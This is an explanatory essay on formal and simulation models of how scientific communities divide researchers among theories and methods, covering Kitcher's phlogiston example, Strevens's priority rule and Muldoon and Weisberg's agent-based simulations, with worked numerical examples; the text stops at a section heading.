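# Formal models of the division of cognitive labor in scientific communities, and what they imply for judging AI risk

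## Why a research community should not always back its best theory together

The division of cognitive labor is the way a community's researchers are spread across different theories, methods or questions. Every field has such a division, usually unplanned, and some serve a field better than others. Since about 1990, philosophers of science have used mathematics from economics, and later computer simulation, to work out which divisions work better and why. They ask how many people should work on an approach that looks second best, how freely results should circulate, and what mix of researchers discovers the most. People who try to judge the risks of artificial intelligence face the same questions about their own community.

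Much of this work goes back to an example from chemistry in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's "new chemistry", which explained burning by oxygen, had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supported phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49, and that an experiment of Lavoisier's at noon reversed the two numbers. If every chemist is rational, in the sense of siding with whichever theory the evidence favors, they all change sides as soon as they hear the result. No one is left to find out whether the phlogiston theory could have overcome its difficulties, even though its support has dropped by only 0.02.

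Kitcher argues that a "philosopher-monarch" with power over the scientific workforce would think this a bad arrangement. Because the evidence is so evenly balanced, it would be better if some chemists saw the merits less clearly and kept to their old theory for a while. Something like this did happen. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston into the 1790s. In the 1920s and 1930s a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift even though geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that the necessary forces were impossibly large. Kitcher thinks both communities were better off for their holdouts. Two cases cannot show that stubborn minorities usually benefit their fields, especially since du Toit's side went on to win, so the claim has to rest on the general argument.

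Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, gives good grounds for objecting that real scientists never agree as neatly as the chemists in the story. He lists five marks of a good theory (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) and argues that they are imprecise and often conflict. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which phlogiston chemists had scarcely attempted. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more, and reasonable chemists decided differently.

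Kitcher credits Kuhn with posing the problem but does not think that reasonable disagreement solves it. Sometimes everyone ought to agree that one theory is weaker, yet the community would still want someone working on it. Reasonable disagreement also does not guarantee a useful split. If it was equally reasonable in 1930 to accept or reject continental drift, geologists should have divided much more evenly than they did.

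### Good reasoners, bad groups

Kitcher frames the general problem by comparing two distributions of researchers: the one that results when each person adopts the option best supported by the evidence, and the one that gives the community its best chance of reaching its goal. Where they differ, what is reasonable for each researcher is bad for the group. A scientist can aim to maximize her own true beliefs or those of the whole community, including its future members. If she takes the community's aim seriously, she may have to accept pursuing the inferior theory herself.

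Economists know this kind of conflict from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but when both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. The chemists of 1787 are a stranger case because none of them is selfish, and they all want the truth and follow the evidence.

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks proved that a method for choosing theories can be good for a lone scientist but bad for a group, or the reverse. In their model, each scientist repeatedly chooses a theory to test, then sees her own result, which depends partly on chance, and the results of certain colleagues. A method counts as good for a lone scientist if her probability of testing a best theory approaches one over time.

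Suppose a psychologist tests a randomly chosen theory with probability of about 1/*n* at step *n* of her inquiry, and otherwise tests the theory with the best record so far. Working alone, she eventually finds the best theory. Her random tests become rarer, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she keeps returning to every theory. Now suppose she experiments less when colleagues supply her with evidence. Under one such rule, two colleagues who share everything with her reduce the probability of a random test to 1/*n*³. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is only about 1.2, so after the first step she will hardly ever test a theory at random again. If her colleagues follow the same rule, all three can settle permanently on an inferior theory, even though each would have found the best one alone.

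Partisans, by contrast, use a method that works poorly alone but can work well in a community. Each has a favorite theory, returns to it with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise tests whichever theory has the best record. A partisan working alone may never try anything else if the favorite does well early on. But a connected community with at least one partisan for every theory finds a best theory, because somebody keeps testing each one and the partisans learn from one another's results.

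These theorems concern the infinitely long run, so they don't establish how long a real field would take. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also proved that a group succeeds if every member uses a method that would succeed no matter what methods the others used. Whether individual and group standards conflict therefore depends on how demanding the individual standard is.

### Belief, effort and evidence

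In Kitcher's story, the chemists all believe the same theory, work on it, and have seen the same evidence. Any one of these could vary while the others stayed fixed. Chemists who agreed on how likely each theory was to be true could still divide their effort between the two. Chemists who had seen the same experiments could disagree about what they showed. And if news travelled slowly, and chemists in Paris had heard of Lavoisier's result but those in Edinburgh had not, belief and effort would differ between the two cities without anyone reasoning badly.

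This suggests an easy solution to the puzzle. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Laudan had distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, which means doing research to test, extend or apply it. Perhaps every chemist should have believed the better-supported theory while some pursued the other. Only the way they divided their research would matter to the community, so sharing a belief would do no harm.

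Kitcher doubts that distinguishing between believing a theory and pursuing it is enough to justify work on the less likely theory. If a scientist aims to have true beliefs, it seems she should also pursue the theory more likely to be true, since working on a false theory is likely to lead to more false beliefs. Working on a theory that she and other researchers all consider inferior begins to look rational only when she takes those researchers into account.

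Part of the answer, according to Fleisher's *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022), is that the neglect of a theory can be a reason to pursue it. His main example is peptic ulcers. In 1980 the medical consensus blamed stomach acid, and around then Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to pursue the theory that bacteria caused many ulcers, for which they later won a Nobel Prize. Fleisher supposes, for illustration, that a reasonable person at the time would have given the bacterial theory a probability of about 0.15. Almost no researchers were working on it. He thinks this gave researchers a reason to take it up for the sake of good inquiry, apart from any hope of fame. The neglect was, if anything, evidence against the theory, because a theory that everyone avoids is probably one that competent people have judged unlikely.

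Fleisher's account also challenges the claim that pursuing a false theory breeds falsehood, because pursuit includes testing, and a community learns something when a theory fails a test. But the rest of Kitcher's doubt stands. Fleisher's reason applies only to a researcher who knows how the work is currently divided and wants the collective inquiry to go well. It also doesn't determine who should switch theories. If all the chemists noticed at once that nobody was working on phlogiston, and all switched to it, the community would still be uniform. The share of the field that should work on a theory depends on how much each extra worker improves its chances, which is the central quantity in Kitcher's model. A probability of 0.15 therefore does not mean that 15% of the field should work on the theory.

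### Exploration, exploitation and credence

Choosing what to work on is hard partly because researchers learn about an approach mainly by trying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) gives the example of a scientist looking for a better treatment for a disease. She can build on the dominant idea about its cause, or try a new idea that will probably fail but might lead to a breakthrough. Using the option that looks best now is called exploitation, and trying options whose worth is uncertain is called exploration. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, argued that organizations tend to improve at exploitation faster than at exploration, which helps them in the short run but can ruin them in the long run.

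Many of the models represent this choice as a choice among slot machines, and are called bandit models after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. Agents repeatedly choose an option and see a result that depends partly on chance, and so learn which option tends to give the best results. Each agent has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that a given option is the best. The agent updates its credences by Bayes's rule, multiplying the credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling so that the credences add up to 1.

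Suppose a doctor knows that the old treatment cures half of all patients. The new one cures either 60% or 40%, and she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. She tries it on one patient, who does not recover. That outcome had probability 0.4 if the new treatment is the better one and 0.6 if it is the worse, so her credence that it is better becomes (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4. She now expects the new treatment to cure 48% of patients, slightly fewer than the old one. If she always uses the treatment that looks best, she goes back to the old one, and her credence stays at 0.4 because using the old treatment teaches her nothing about the new one. Even if the new treatment is better, there was a 40% chance that she would abandon it this way while reasoning correctly.

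In a group, someone else might keep exploring when one scientist stops, but this also creates a problem. Everyone gains from the results of exploration, while only the explorer gives up the option that looks best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman in which each scientist explores only as much as is best for that scientist. They leave exploration to one another, so the community gets too little of it.

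### Networks and simulated communities

Whether the doctor's colleagues also give up depends on whether they hear about her patient. Modelers represent who sees whose results as a communication network. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbors. A wheel adds one researcher at the hub who exchanges results with everybody. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. With ten researchers, a cycle has 10 links, a wheel has 18 and a complete network has 45. The models usually hold the network fixed and let results pass only between direct neighbors, so a distant colleague can influence the doctor only by changing what the people in between decide to try.

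With more than a handful of researchers, the mathematics becomes too hard to do by hand, so modelers use agent-based models, which are computer simulations in which many individuals follow simple rules, and observe what the group does. In a typical bandit simulation, each agent starts with a random credence, picks the option it rates higher, draws a result by chance, and updates on that result and its neighbors' results. The computer repeats the round until the community settles, then reruns the simulation, often thousands of times, with new starting credences.

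Social scientists had used such simulations since the 1970s, for instance to study how neighborhoods segregate. Philosophers of science came to them through economics. Kitcher, in his paper, and Alvin Goldman and Moshe Shaked, in a 1991 model, treated scientists much as economists treat people in a market, and asked whether self-interest could lead scientists to serve the community's goals. Zollman's network simulations followed in 2007. In 2009 Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published the first epistemic landscape, a simulated map on which each point is a research approach and the point's height is the approach's value.

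Scientists in the simulations know less than those in the economic models. Weisberg (2010) points out in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* that the economic models assume every scientist knows what all the others are working on and how likely each project is to succeed. Agents in a network know only their own results and their neighbors', though in the early versions they all reason alike. Agents on a landscape see only nearby approaches and can follow different strategies. A simulation shows what follows from its rules, but evidence from outside the model is needed to establish whether real scientists behave enough like the simulated ones.

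### What counts as success

To say that one community does better than another, a modeler has to choose what to measure, and the choices differ.

| Measure | What it counts | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of discovery | The chance that some approach delivers the answer | Economic models such as Kitcher's |
| Share of runs ending in the truth | How often the simulated community settles on the better option | Network models |
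| Speed | How many rounds pass before a discovery or a consensus | All of them |
| Peaks found | Whether anyone reaches the most valuable approaches | Landscape models |
| Epistemic progress | The share of all valuable approaches that someone has tried | Landscape models |
| Total progress | The share of all approaches, valuable or not, that someone has tried | Landscape models |

A community that reaches the truth more often can also be slower to reach it. In Zollman's simulations, as Weisberg reports them, ten scientists in a cycle, where each sees only two neighbors' results, reached the truth more often than ten in a complete network, where everyone sees everyone's results. But when the complete network reached the truth, it did so about five times faster. Which network is preferable depends on how harmful delays and mistakes are, which can't be determined from the simulations.

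A discovery also differs from a consensus. Kitcher's main model assumes that anyone can recognize a correct answer once somebody has it, so one success is enough for the whole community. That is plausible for the structure of a molecule. But when an answer is hard to check, a lone researcher may be right for decades without persuading the field, and a measure that counts only discoveries would still count this as a success.

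Even a single scientist's success can depend on whether we judge her by her beliefs or her actions. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues describe a scientist who tests every available theory in strict rotation, forever. Her estimates of the theories' worth become arbitrarily accurate, so she succeeds completely by the standard of belief. But they count her as a failure because they measure what scientists end up doing, and she spends as much time on the worst theory as on the best.

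## Kitcher's model: dividing researchers between two methods

Kitcher makes his argument with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use method I, X-ray crystallography, in which they rule out possible arrangements of atoms using X-ray photographs, or method II, in which they guess at structures and build them out of tinker toys. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with method I, so all of them, being rational, use it. In the story, only method II could have solved the problem, so the chemists are "still working on the problem."

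The community's chance of success depends on each method's return function, p(n), the probability that the method succeeds if n researchers work on it. Kitcher assumes that this function is zero when nobody works on the method, rises with every extra researcher, and approaches a ceiling. He calls the ceiling the method's intrinsic promise, its chance of success with unlimited labor. He admits that real return functions sometimes fall, as when too many biologists crowd into the field to watch an easily disturbed animal.

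Of N chemists, n use method I and the other N − n use method II. Kitcher also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the chance that somebody finds the structure is p1(n) + p2(N − n). The community optimum is the split that maximizes this sum. The individually rational distribution is the split that results when each chemist chooses the method she judges best. She might compare the two ceilings, each method's chance of success if she worked on it alone, or each method's chance of success once she joined the people already using it. Whichever comparison the chemists make, the whole community can end up using method I.

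### The best split

Kitcher first tries a return function with steadily diminishing returns:

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the ceiling and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. With k = 0.1, each new researcher adds about 10% less than the one before. The community's chance of an answer is then

p1(1 − e^(−kn)) + p2(1 − e^(−k(N − n))).

At the best split, moving one more person in either direction gains nothing, so the two methods' marginal returns are equal: p1·e^(−kn) = p2·e^(−k(N − n)). Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

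n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k.

The formula starts from an equal split and moves (ln p1 − ln p2)/2k researchers to the better method. That number does not depend on the size of the community, so a very large community should divide almost evenly even when one method is much more promising. In a small community, everyone may need to work on the better method. Method II gets researchers only if n is less than N, which happens when ln p1 − ln p2 < kN. Splitting is therefore best when the community is large enough, the methods respond quickly enough to effort, or their ceilings are close enough together.

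With 20 chemists, k = 0.1, and ceilings of 0.6 for method I and 0.3 for method II, the chance of an answer if everyone uses method I is 0.6(1 − e^(−2)), or about 0.52. The formula gives n = 13.5. In whole numbers, the best split is 13 chemists on method I and 7 on method II, which raises the chance to about 0.59 and is very slightly better than 14 and 6. If there were seven chemists or fewer, all of them should use method I, but with eight or more, at least one should use method II.

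The gain from dividing researchers depends heavily on the assumption that the two methods cannot both succeed. Kitcher calls this assumption nontrivial, but says that it only simplifies the algebra and that qualitatively similar conclusions hold without it. If the two methods instead succeed or fail independently, the best split is 16 to 4, which raises the chance of an answer from 0.52 to only 0.53. Kitcher is right that the community should still divide, but the gain is about a sixth of what it was under the original assumption, because a second method helps most when it works in exactly the cases where the first one fails.

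### When a method needs a critical mass

Diminishing returns from the very first researcher may be unrealistic. A method may need several people before it gets anywhere, perhaps because they have to build instruments or check one another's work. Kitcher's other return function is S-shaped. It rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

p(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N² while n is below kN, and p(n) = p from there on.

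In this formula, k is instead the fraction of the community needed to raise a method's probability of success to its maximum. If k = 0.3 and there are 20 chemists, six are enough. One chemist gives the method 7% of that maximum probability, and three give it half.

If k is below 1/2, the community has enough people to exhaust both methods and should do so. In the example with k = 0.3, any split with at least six people on each method gives 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If k is between 1/2 and 1, the community can exhaust one method but not both, and it can be best to exhaust neither. With k = 0.6, a method needs 12 people. Putting 12 on method I and 8 on method II gives 0.82, but 11 and 9 gives 0.84, because the twelfth person adds almost nothing to method I and a good deal to method II. Once k reaches 1, everyone should use method I. At k = 1, an even split would give 0.45 instead of 0.6, because each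 group would have only half the people needed to exhaust its method.

So the case for diversity depends on how an approach's chance of success changes with the number of people working on it, which nobody has measured. If a few people can make progress on a neglected approach, it is worth assigning them to it. But if the approach needs thirty people and the field can spare only five, those five would do more good elsewhere.

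### Ambitious chemists

Kitcher then imagines a neighboring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists". They care only about a prize for finding the structure. If a method succeeds, everyone who was using it has an equal chance of winning, so a chemist who shares a method with n − 1 others has a chance of p(n)/n. He compares this to a lottery that may not pay out at all, and in which more tickets mean a smaller chance for each holder. A chemist on method I will switch if

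p2(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p1(n)/n.

If all 20 chemists from the first example start on method I, each has a 0.0259 chance of the prize. A chemist who moved to method II would have a chance of 0.0285, so one moves. A second would have a chance of 0.0272 if she moved and 0.0269 if she stayed, so she moves too. A third would have a chance of 0.0259 if she moved and 0.0278 if she stayed, so she stays. The division settles at 18 on method I and 2 on method II, and neither of the two who moved would improve her chance by going back.

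| Chemists on methods I and II | Chance that method I succeeds | Chance that method II succeeds | Chance of an answer | Prize chance for each user of method I | Prize chance for each user of method II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.5188 | 0 | 0.5188 | 0.026 | – |
| 18 and 2 | 0.5008 | 0.0544 | 0.5552 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| 13 and 7 | 0.4365 | 0.1510 | 0.5875 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.3793 | 0.1896 | 0.5689 | 0.038 | 0.019 |

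The egoists do better than the high-minded chemists, but they get only about half of the possible improvement. Each of them considers a method's average return per person, but the best division for the community depends on how much one more person would add. With 18 chemists on method I and 2 on method II, the eighteenth user of method I adds only 0.010 to the chance of an answer, while a third user of method II would add 0.023. No one switches, because a chemist on the crowded method shares equally in successes that her colleagues would have had without her. In communities of 8 to 17 chemists with these numbers, the prize has no effect, because no one has a reason to switch even though at least one person should for the community's sake.

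Raising the prize for an answer found by method II could fix this. If that prize were 50% larger, the split would settle at 13 to 7. In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, Kleinberg and Oren study a more general model and find that giving some research questions more credit than they deserve can make a community more productive.

Kitcher's own claim is more optimistic, but it applies to methods that respond quickly to effort (large k). He shows that self-interested chemists then settle near n = p1N/(p1 + p2) and can come arbitrarily close to the best possible result. For the 20 chemists, this approximation gives 13.3, which is close to the optimum only by coincidence, because k = 0.1 is far too small for the approximation to apply. It works well with k = 1. The self-interested chemists then split 14 to 6 and have a 0.899 chance of an answer, compared with 0.900 for the best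 split and 0.600 if everyone used method I.

With the S-shaped function, the egoists may all stay on method I. Suppose there are again 20 chemists and k = 0.3, so that six people are enough to give a method its maximum chance of success. A chemist who switches to method II by herself has a 0.022 chance of the prize, against 0.030 if she stays. But if two switch together, each has a chance of 0.039. Others then want to follow, and the community can settle at 14 on method I and 6 on method II, which gives both methods their maximum chance of success. Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" may be useful, because a laboratory director who changes her mind and takes her graduate students with her can move enough people at once to make switching worthwhile.

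Kitcher thinks large communities are more likely to get stuck in this way. That follows partly from how he wrote the function, in which the number of people needed to exhaust a method is a fixed fraction of the community. It is not obvious why a method should need more workers just because the field has grown. If the number stayed constant, growth would make leaving more attractive, as it does with diminishing returns.

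### Stubborn chemists

Kitcher's equations do not include stubbornness. He only remarks that perseverance, personal investment, national loyalty and political commitment might also bring a community closer to its optimum. We can check this with the example of the 20 chemists. If some of them insist on method II whatever anyone tells them, and the rest use method I, the community does better than if everyone used method I, as long as no more than 13 are stubborn. Seven stubborn chemists would be ideal, and would give a better chance of an answer than the prize can. With 15, the chance falls to 0.47.

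That is a wide margin for error, though it narrows if both methods can succeed. But stubborn people don't respond to crowding, so nothing moves their number toward seven. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) summarizes, Miriam Solomon agrees that individually irrational scientists can make a community more rational by continuing to work on a theory that explains data its rivals do not. She adds that this requires biases to be suitably distributed across the community.

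Kitcher's model leaves out that a prize for being right also rewards people for appearing to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that without a strong chance of detection, the desire for credit is as much a reason to cheat as a reason not to. Credit may also be a poor way to change how adventurous scientists are. In Heesen's model, from *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, each scientist trades off a project's impact, speed and chance of success to earn credit as fast as possible. Her choice depends mainly on which kind of work she is predisposed to do well, so credit does not steer the community toward a good mixture of risk-takers and cautious scientists.

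### From methods to theories

The phlogiston puzzle concerned theories, for which the algebra is harder. A method either finds the structure or doesn't, but we have to consider both whether a theory is true and whether it can overcome its current problems. Kitcher simplifies by assuming that one of two theories is true, that everyone agrees on their probabilities q1 and q2, with q1 slightly larger, and that only a true theory can overcome all its problems.

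If everyone works on the leading theory and it is true, the community gains a value u1. If it is false, the community loses the same amount. The expected value of staying together is therefore (q1 − q2)u1. If the community divides, it gains a smaller value u2 when the dispute is resolved, meaning that one theory has overcome its problems and the other has had a fair chance and failed. Otherwise it gains nothing. Suppose that there are enough people to give both theories a full trial, and that a true theory then overcomes its problems with probability p. Dividing is better if

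p·u2 > (q1 − q2)u1.

For the chemists of 1787, q1 − q2 was 0.02. If p is 0.5 and u2 is half of u1, the left side is 0.25u1 and the right side is 0.02u1, so they should certainly have divided. With the same values, the community should stop dividing once the leading theory's probability passes 0.625.

This result depends heavily on how bad it is for everyone to be wrong together. Kitcher counts that as a loss as large as the gain from being right together. If it were no worse than an unresolved dispute, staying together would be worth q1·u1, or 0.51u1 in the example, and all the chemists should have followed the leading theory. His remark that the values can be adjusted to the situation therefore matters, because the case for dividing is strong in a field where a shared error does serious damage but may disappear where it only wastes some time.

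Ambition can also help. If scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory, they divide in proportion to the theories' probabilities, 51 to 49 among a hundred chemists. But Kitcher derives this for a community that has already divided, so it explains how a split could persist better than how unanimous chemists would come to split.

### What the chemists have to know

The model assumes that every chemist knows both return functions and how many chemists are currently using each method. Kitcher defends this as the same kind of idealization philosophers make when they assign exact probabilities to theories. Scientists do have a rough sense that a method is overcrowded, or that it will make no progress without more people, and the model replaces that sense with numbers.

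Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, doubt that scientists could agree on the model's probabilities of success. They argue that phlogiston chemistry could never have explained combustion, so its real chance of success was zero however many scientists worked on it. A return function with values between zero and one must then describe somebody's expectations. Scientists' expectations differ, and a new project provides little past experience that could bring them into agreement. Two scientists can agree that one project is more promising and still disagree about how much another worker would add to it.

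Disagreement about the methods' chances of success need not be harmful. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, reports Alvin Goldman's point that such disagreement will lead even scientists who care only about the truth to divide between the methods, with no prize to motivate them. Viola adds that scientists might also all agree on the wrong estimate, in which case selfish motives could lead some of them to work on a method that everyone underrates.

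Winning the prize also depends on people recognizing a correct answer, and in many fields the judges are the researcher's own colleagues, most of whom use the dominant method. Even a 10% chance that colleagues would fail to recognize a correct answer from method II would stop any of the 20 chemists from leaving method I. It would lower the first defector's chance of the prize from 0.0285 to 0.0257, just below the 0.0259 she would have by staying.

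The model also assumes that researchers can switch methods without time or effort. Viola objects that an experimenter who changes methods may need weeks or months of retraining, and that some scientists will never change. If so, training and hiring mostly determine a field's division of labor, and a department full of one school's followers will tend to hire more of them. Funding agencies also affect the division. Viola's example is the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission funded to simulate a brain on computers, working upward from single neurons. In July 2014 almost 800 scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider, because they feared that the project would crowd out research that starts from the brain's higher functions. Few of them could have corrected the balance just by changing what they worked on, since their new work would also have needed funding.

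The model also doesn't allow for change over time. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out that the theories in Kitcher's model exist from the start, whereas in reality some researchers have to spend their time inventing new ones. It also describes a 1999 model by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf in which a theory becomes more attractive as more scientists adopt it. Such a community can settle on a theory that isn't the best, and may keep it even when there is better evidence for a rival.

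### Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations

Muldoon and Weisberg tested how much the knowledge assumptions matter by simulating each scientist separately. They placed 500 agents at random on a square 35 units wide whose opposite edges join, so that no agent is at the margin. Distance represents how hard it is for two scientists to communicate. Each agent sees what every agent within a set radius is working on, and a radius of about 24 units takes in everyone.

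The agents start on randomly chosen projects. In random order, each one works out how much it would add to the success of either project, given the colleagues it can see, and picks the one with the higher expected reward. This process repeats ten times so that the community can settle. Agents earn rewards in proportion to what they add, under a scheme that Muldoon and Weisberg took from the philosopher Michael Strevens, whereas Kitcher's chemists have equal chances at a prize. The simulations therefore test the general idea that informed self-interest divides labor well, rather than his particular rule.

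The results supported the idea when every agent could see all the others. Small communities worked only on the easier of two projects, and as communities grew, a larger share of agents took up the harder one, eventually a majority. The researchers then fixed the number of agents at 500, gave both projects the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, and shortened the radius. At 12 units or less, most agents worked on the easier project, although the community needed most of them on the harder one. Below 7 units, no agents worked on the harder project.

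An agent with a radius of 12 units sees a little over a third of the community, and one with a radius of 7 sees about an eighth. So even agents who know what dozens of colleagues are doing choose badly, because they act as if the colleagues they can't see don't exist. The easier project looks short of workers to each of them, so they all join it.

Scientists know that their field contains people they have never met, and could extrapolate from the ones they know. Muldoon and Weisberg reject this possibility, arguing that scientists mostly know people who work on similar things, which biases their sample, and that they have no good way to find out how large the field is. Both points are fair, but Muldoon and Weisberg did not simulate agents who make a rough correction. A researcher who knows 60 people in a field of 500 and guesses that it has 300 would make a much smaller mistake than the simulated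 agents, who in effect guess 60, so the collapse onto a single project is probably an extreme case.

In another set of runs, every agent could see everyone, but the agents disagreed about how easy the projects were. The true easiness values were 0.02 and 0.03, with a higher value meaning that a project needs fewer workers. Each agent drew its own estimates from a bell curve centered on the true values. The share of agents who ended up on the wrong project was 1% when the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.005, 2.5% when it was 0.01, and 7% when it was 0.02. Raising the easier project's value to 0.06 increased the last figure to nearly 12%. In these runs, too many agents chose the easier project. With only 50 agents, however, about 17% wrongly chose the harder project even at the smallest level of disagreement.

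Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that the result is not robust to either change, but the two changes have very different effects. The agents who misplaced 7% of the workforce disagreed enormously, since a standard deviation of 0.02 is as large as the harder project's true easiness value. Even then, few discoveries would be lost. Under the paper's success formula, moving 35 of 500 agents from the harder project to the easier one lowers the two projects' combined chance of success by less than 0.1%, because both already have nearly all the people they can use. Having nobody on the harder project, however, is a serious loss by any measure. The formula also has diminishing returns throughout, so the simulations do not test what happens when a project needs a critical mass of researchers.

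The two kinds of ignorance interacted when the researchers combined them. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and a radius between 24 and 9 units, the agents divided themselves between the projects less well than under either limitation alone. As the radius shrank from 9 to 5 units, the division improved again. Short-sighted agents crowd onto the easier project, but some of them mistake the harder project for an easy one and join it, which partly offsets the crowding.

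## Strevens's model: how credit for being first spreads researchers out

In Kitcher's model, only one of the two methods can succeed, so his egoists compete for a prize but never race the chemists using the other method. Real scientists often do race. Newton and Leibniz fought over who had invented calculus, and MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, fought over the gene-editing technology CRISPR. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that such disputes come from a norm of science, the priority rule. Under this rule, as Romero describes it in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017), the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, and later discoverers get very little or nothing. The credit is mostly recognition from other scientists, which can bring prizes, promotions or a disease named after the discoverer.

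Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the priority rule helps to distribute researchers among research programs, the different routes to the same goal, in a way that benefits society. In his account, the rule rewards achievement rather than effort or talent, and it counts only the first discovery as an achievement. This looks wasteful and unfair, since someone who finishes a week late may have worked just as hard and just as well.

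### Three ways to reward a researcher

Strevens compares three reward schemes, which he calls Marge, Goal and Priority. Marge rewards researchers for their marginal contribution, which is how much each one raises her program's chance of success. Goal rewards the members of a program whenever it reaches its goal, even if another program reached the same goal earlier. Priority rewards them only if their program is first.

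Suppose 40 researchers can join either a strong program, whose chance of success has a ceiling of 0.9, or a weak one with a ceiling of 0.6. Both programs have Kitcher's return function with diminishing returns and k = 0.1, and they succeed or fail independently. Under Goal and Priority, a program's members share its reward equally, and if both programs succeed, each program is equally likely to have been first. These numbers are only an illustration, since Strevens does not commit to a particular return function.

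Thirty-nine researchers have already chosen, 27 of them the strong program and 12 the weak one. The last researcher has to decide.

Under the Marge reward scheme, a researcher joins the program whose chance of success she would raise more. She would raise the strong program's chance from 0.840 to 0.845 and the weak program's from 0.419 to 0.436. She therefore joins the weak program, where she adds about three times as much.

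Under Goal, she compares her expected share of the reward in each program. In the strong program, she would get 1/28 of a reward that comes with probability 0.845, so her expected share is 0.0302. In the weak program, she would get 1/13 of a reward that comes with probability 0.436, so her expected share is 0.0336. She still joins the weak program, though the difference is now small.

Under Priority, she also has to consider losing the race. Even if the weak program succeeds, there is a 42% chance that the strong one will have succeeded earlier, which reduces the value of joining the weak program to 0.0195. If the strong program succeeds, the chance that the weak one beat it is only 21%, so joining the strong program is worth 0.0239, and she joins it.

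If a second discovery is worth nothing, the community gains from her work only when the other program fails. Joining the strong program would then raise the chance of an answer by 0.0033, and joining the weak one would raise it by 0.0028, so Priority is the only scheme that leads her to the right choice.

| Reward scheme | Value of joining the strong program | Value of joining the weak program | Where all 40 settle (strong–weak) | Chance of an answer |
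|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge | 0.0058 | 0.0172 | 22–18 | 0.9003 |
| Goal | 0.0302 | 0.0336 | 26–14 | 0.9086 |
| Priority | 0.0239 | 0.0195 | 31–9 | 0.9095 |
| Best for the community | 0.0033 | 0.0028 | 29–11 | 0.9103 |

If all 40 researchers joined the strong program, the chance of an answer would be 0.8835. Most of the benefit therefore comes from dividing them between programs at all, and the choice between Goal and Priority hardly matters in this example.

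Under the priority rule, researchers spread out because members of a program share its credit, and a crowd makes each share smaller. Competition between programs draws some of them back to the favorite, because nobody wants to be on the team that will probably lose. Weisberg describes the wish to be first as pushing scientists toward projects with fewer people, but this is true only of competition within a program.

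### When a second discovery is worth little

Some of that drawing back is good for the community. Kitcher's best split depended on the difference between ln p1 and ln p2, where p1 and p2 are the two ceilings. When both programs can succeed but only the first success has any value, the algebra is the same except that odds replace probabilities:

n = (kN + ln[p1/(1 − p1)] − ln[p2/(1 − p2)]) / 2k.

With ceilings of 0.9 and 0.6, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and n is about 29. The best split favors the strong program more than the 22 to 18 split given by Kitcher's formula, because a weak program's success is often redundant. Strevens concludes that the priority rule is especially well suited to such situations, which he considers characteristic of science. He later wrote that the first program to succeed gets all the credit because it makes the whole contribution.

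The priority rule does worse when a second success is valuable in its own right. For example, two vaccines for the same disease may suit different patients. If the second success were worth as much as the first, the best split in the example would be 22 to 18, which is what Marge produces. The rule would leave the weak program with half the people it should have.

Even when a second success is worthless, the rule can draw too many people to the better method. Under the assumptions above, if Kitcher's 20 chemists followed the rule when choosing between methods with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, all 20 would use the better one, although the best split is 16 to 4. How well the rule works depends on the numbers and on whether researchers know them. Muldoon and Weisberg showed that assuming they do is demanding.

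Scientists who come second may also lose less than the model supposes. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, to identify races between teams in structural biology. The losing teams were less likely to publish in top journals, and their papers received 21% fewer citations. If citations measured credit, a runner-up would keep 79% of the reward, and the 40 researchers would settle at 27 to 13, close to what Goal produces. But researchers' choices depend on how much they expect to lose, and Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences of being scooped are "catastrophic when they're probably not". They may therefore behave as if the winner took nearly everything.

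### Findings that nobody checks

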